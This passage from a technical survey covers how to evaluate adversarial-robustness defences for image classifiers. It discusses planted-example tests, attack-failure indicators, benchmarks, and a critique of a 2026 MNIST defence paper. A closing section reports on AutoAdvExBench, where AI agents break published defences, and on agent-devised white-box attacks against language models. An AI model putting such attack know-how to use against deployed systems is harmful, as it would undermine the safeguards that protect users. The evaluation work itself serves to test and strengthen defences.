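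The tester then plots this accuracy against the budget, raising the budget until the accuracy reaches zero. The plot also shows whether the sanity limits hold.

A claim that goes beyond digits needs testing on a harder dataset, usually CIFAR-10, to catch defences that depend on nearly black-and-white pixels. Ding and colleagues' smoothed digits provide a first test for the same weakness that takes less compute. For defences meant to be robust in general, the guide also suggests testing with rotations, noise and everyday corruptions, provided the network was not trained on them.

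Releasing the code and the trained weights lets other people find the remaining mistakes. Without them, checking a defence takes much longer. Athalye and his co-authors spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defences as attacking them. Even with public code, many defences don't run. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) started with 211 suitable papers that had public code when they built *AutoAdvExBench*, a collection of defences for AI agents to attack, and got the defences in only 46 of them to run. Outdated software libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures.

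### Testing the attack itself

When an attack fails, the tester cannot tell whether the network is robust or the attack is broken. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, get around this by planting an adversarial example and checking whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Make many randomly altered copies of the image, most of them well inside the budget and at least one exactly at its edge.
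2. Run the copies through the defended network and record the output of its last hidden layer.
3. Replace the network's final layer with a new one that gives one answer for the inner copies and another for the copies at the edge. If no such layer separates them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the clean image.

The copies at the edge are within the budget and are classified differently from the clean image, so an adversarial example must exist. A sound attack should find one nearly every time, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of images. They also try as many random changes as the attack has steps. If the random changes succeed about as often as the attack, the test was too easy to show whether the attack is sound.

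They applied this test to the original attacks on thirteen published defences, and eleven of the attacks failed it. One attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The evaluation code had left part of the network in training mode, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed with a perfect score, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

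Passing the planted test is necessary but not sufficient, because two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack pushed each image away from the model's predicted label rather than its true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The planted test cannot reveal this flaw, because the modified network classifies every clean image correctly. In the other, random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of images. The test also assumes an ordinary final layer, and it may be impossible to apply to classifiers such as ABS, the MNIST model that redraws each digit.

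Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for trouble inside the search. Their software raises a warning if the gradient is zero, if the loss jumps around near the image, or if an attack fails even with no limit on the changes. Another warning concerns searches that stop too soon. It compares the improvement over the last *k* of *n* steps with the improvement over the whole run:

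$$D = \frac{b_{n-k} - b_n}{b_0 - b_n}$$

Here the attack tries to lower its loss, *b*₀ is the loss at the start, and *b*ᵢ is the lowest value reached by step *i*. Suppose the loss starts at 5, has fallen to 1.2 with ten steps left, and ends at 1. Then *D* is 0.2/4, or 5%. Pintor and colleagues treat a *D* of 1% or more as a sign that the attack needed more steps.

They also found a mistake in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. The code returned the last image the search reached, even if an earlier one had fooled the model. For one defence, this discarded successful adversarial examples for 23% of the images.

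The table gives accuracy on 100 test images for four of the defences examined. AutoPGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. It has two variants, one using a loss based on probabilities and the other a loss based on logits.

| Defence | Original attack | AutoPGD, probabilities | AutoPGD, logits | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
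| *k*-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| Detector by Sotgiu and colleagues | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

Neither version of AutoPGD was reliable alone. The probability-based one did worse than the original attack on defensive distillation, and the logit-based one missed most adversarial examples for Yu's detector. Both versions overstated the accuracy of *k*-Winners-Take-All by about 20 percentage points or more. This defence sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero, which makes the loss jump with every small change to the image. The repaired attack on it averaged the gradient over 2,000 nearby points.

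Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a run without warnings does not prove robustness. A defence can also trigger a warning without being refuted. Six well-regarded CIFAR-10 models triggered the warning for unlimited attacks, each on 2 to 10 of the 10 images tested. This shows that AutoPGD can get stuck on these models, but not how far their accuracy at the usual budget is overstated.

Test results also depend on which implementation of an attack is used. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, giving each the same maximum number of queries to the model. For each image, the researchers took the smallest adversarial change that any attack had found, and they scored every attack by how close it came to these across all perturbation budgets. Different implementations of the same attack gave significantly different results, and the researchers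 found five programming errors. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so the ranking may differ on MNIST, but "PGD with 100 steps" is evidently an incomplete description of a test unless it names the code. They also recommend testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones.

### A 2026 paper checked against these steps

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) propose a substitute for adversarial training that takes less computation, and test it on MNIST. Their method uses a penalty instead of the search in PGD training, which often takes 40 gradient computations per update.

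The penalty uses the network's ReLUs. If *z* is the input to the ReLU at layer ℓ, the ReLU changes it by σ(*z*) − *z*. The method passes this difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs left out, which gives φ_ℓ, a rough measure of how that ReLU affects the ten digit scores. Training then adds

$$\mathcal{R} = \sum_{\ell} L\big(f(x)+\gamma\,\phi_\ell(x),\ \hat y(x)\big)$$

where *ŷ*(*x*) is the network's own answer for the clean image and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty is large if adding or subtracting φ_ℓ would change that answer.

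Johnson and Rim measure budgets relative to the ℓ2 length of the image, which averages about 9.2. They claim that their network matches 40-step PGD training up to a relative budget of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.02. They also claim that each pass through the training data is 8.7 times faster than with 40-step training. The accuracies in the table are from AutoAttack.

| Relative ℓ2 budget (absolute) | Undefended | New method | 3-step PGD training | 40-step PGD training |
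|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.48% | 99.53% | 99.43% | 99.46% |
| 0.006 (0.06) | 99.34% | 99.38% | 99.26% | 99.28% |
| 0.010 (0.09) | 99.17% | 99.27% | 99.19% | 99.20% |
| 0.020 (0.18) | 98.63% | 98.97% | 98.96% | 99.02% |
| 0.100 (0.92) | 71.47% | 88.47% | 92.75% | 93.69% |
| 0.150 (1.4) | 17.54% | 60.33% | 72.53% | 76.03% |

At the smallest budgets there is almost nothing to defend against. A relative budget of 0.010 is too small to change every pixel by one grey level, which would take an ℓ2 change of 0.11. At this budget, the number of digits the undefended network classifies correctly is within three of the number for 40-step PGD training, and at 0.006 the undefended network does better. So by the standard Johnson and Rim apply to their own method, an undefended network also matches PGD training.

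Under the attack at 0.010, the new method's network classifies ten more digits correctly than the undefended network, but it already led by five before the attack. It was also the best of 25 networks by validation accuracy, and Johnson and Rim describe no such selection for the other networks. Picking the best of 25 raises validation accuracy by about two standard deviations, which could easily amount to several digits.

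The results at larger budgets are better evidence. At 0.100, the new method is 17 points more accurate than the undefended network. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, so the penalty makes this network more robust under these attacks. But the new method is about 4 points less accurate than 3-step PGD training at the same budget. One pass through the training data takes 12.7 seconds with the new method and about 13.4 with 3-step training, so the new method saves a lot of time only when compared with 40-step training.

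Johnson and Rim took many of the recommended steps:

| Step | What they did |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Stated the norms and budgets; white-box attacks |
| Baselines | One undefended and two PGD-trained networks |
| Standard attacks | AutoAttack and their own PGD with restarts |
| Gradient-free attack | Square Attack, as part of AutoAttack |
| Transfer attack | From the undefended network and a second defended one |
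| Adaptive attack | None reported on the defended network |
| Accuracy against budget | 16 ℓ2 and 7 ℓ∞ budgets, ending before accuracy reaches zero |
| Repeated training | No averages over several networks |
| Harder dataset | None |
| Code | Public |

At a relative budget of 0.075, the defended network's accuracy was 94.94% under the white-box attack and at least 97.28% under both transfer attacks. This is reassuring, because transfer attacks should be weaker than white-box ones.

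Johnson and Rim's own PGD attack is more worrying. On the undefended network at 0.100, it succeeded on 9.79% of digits with 20 runs of 1,000 steps, while AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01%. PGD should work well on a network with no defence, so missing almost two-thirds of the known adversarial examples suggests a problem with the attack's settings or loss, though Johnson and Rim read the gap as confirmation that AutoAttack is strong. If the PGD used in training had the same problem, the two PGD-trained networks may be weaker than they should be.

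The missing adaptive attack matters less here than it would for a defence that processes the image, because this method changes only the training and produces an ordinary network with ordinary gradients. Johnson and Rim built an attack from the directions that their theory identifies, and it fooled the undefended network on 7.79% of digits. They could easily have run it on the defended network too. A stronger adaptive attack might start further from the clean digit, where different ReLUs are active and the penalty no longer describes the network.

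Johnson and Rim acknowledge that they tested only MNIST, that the small margins need to be checked with repeated training runs, and that neither type of defended network keeps useful accuracy at the conventional ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Their results support the claim that a network can gain some robustness on MNIST without gradients with respect to the image. The claim that this matches PGD training is based on budgets too small to tell the methods apart.

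### AI agents as attackers

Designing an adaptive attack takes expertise and time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can do it. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images and must return adversarial versions of the images, within ε = 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benchmark has 51 defences from real research code and 24 that Google researchers had rewritten as simply as possible for a course. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the adversarial images is less than half its clean accuracy.

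In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the best combination of agents broke 87% of the textbook-style defences and 37% of the real ones. The language model Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke almost as many of the textbook-style defences, 75%, but only 13% of the real ones.

The other 63% of the real defences are not necessarily robust. A defence whose accuracy fell from 95% to 50% would count as unbroken, and many of the agents' failures had nothing to do with robustness. The first version of the paper reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and PGD on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the agents kept calling functions that version did not contain.

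These scores are from 2025, and current agents would probably do better. In work on language models, *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods, and argues that every new defence should be tested this way. Human attackers also remain useful against language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that experts still routinely break models that automated attacks cannot.

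Having an AI agent attack an image defence is already cheap enough to be a routine check. In the first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, it cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. A successful attack refutes the robustness claim for the images concerned, which anyone can confirm by running the model on the altered images. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the defence is robust, especially if the agent never got the code to run.

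### Whether to keep MNIST

Researchers disagree about whether defences should still be tested on MNIST. Critics object that success there has often depended on peculiarities of the dataset. For example, rounding the pixels protects digits but ruins photographs, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector relied on the blank margin around the digits. Athalye et al. skipped MNIST whenever a defence was also claimed to work on a larger dataset. MNIST can also hide a defence's drawbacks. Johnson and Rim point out that although their method did not reduce clean accuracy, this may mean little because nearly every network scores above 99%.

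Schott and colleagues argued in 2018 that even MNIST was unsolved. Tramèr and Boneh agreed a year later, after failing to train a network that resisted ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks together. Maini and colleagues later did better, but attacks still fooled their network on about four digits in ten. On this view, researchers who cannot make a classifier robust on simple digits should find out why before moving to harder images.

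MNIST takes little compute and is also useful for testing attacks. A tester can run a new attack on a small network whose exact robust accuracy is known and count the adversarial examples it misses, as Tjeng and colleagues did with PGD. This is rarely possible with photographs.

The objections to MNIST are strongest when it is used to show that a defence works in general. They are weaker when it is used to show that a defence fails, although a defence that fails on digits may still work on photographs, as the dropout detector's larger relative gain on CIFAR-10 showed. The case for keeping MNIST also depends on the threat model. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the best networks already have a certified accuracy above 98%, and at Johnson and Rim's smallest budgets even an undefended network loses almost no accuracy. But attacks in several norms, unfamiliar corruptions and digits that people have relabelled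 still separate good models from bad ones.
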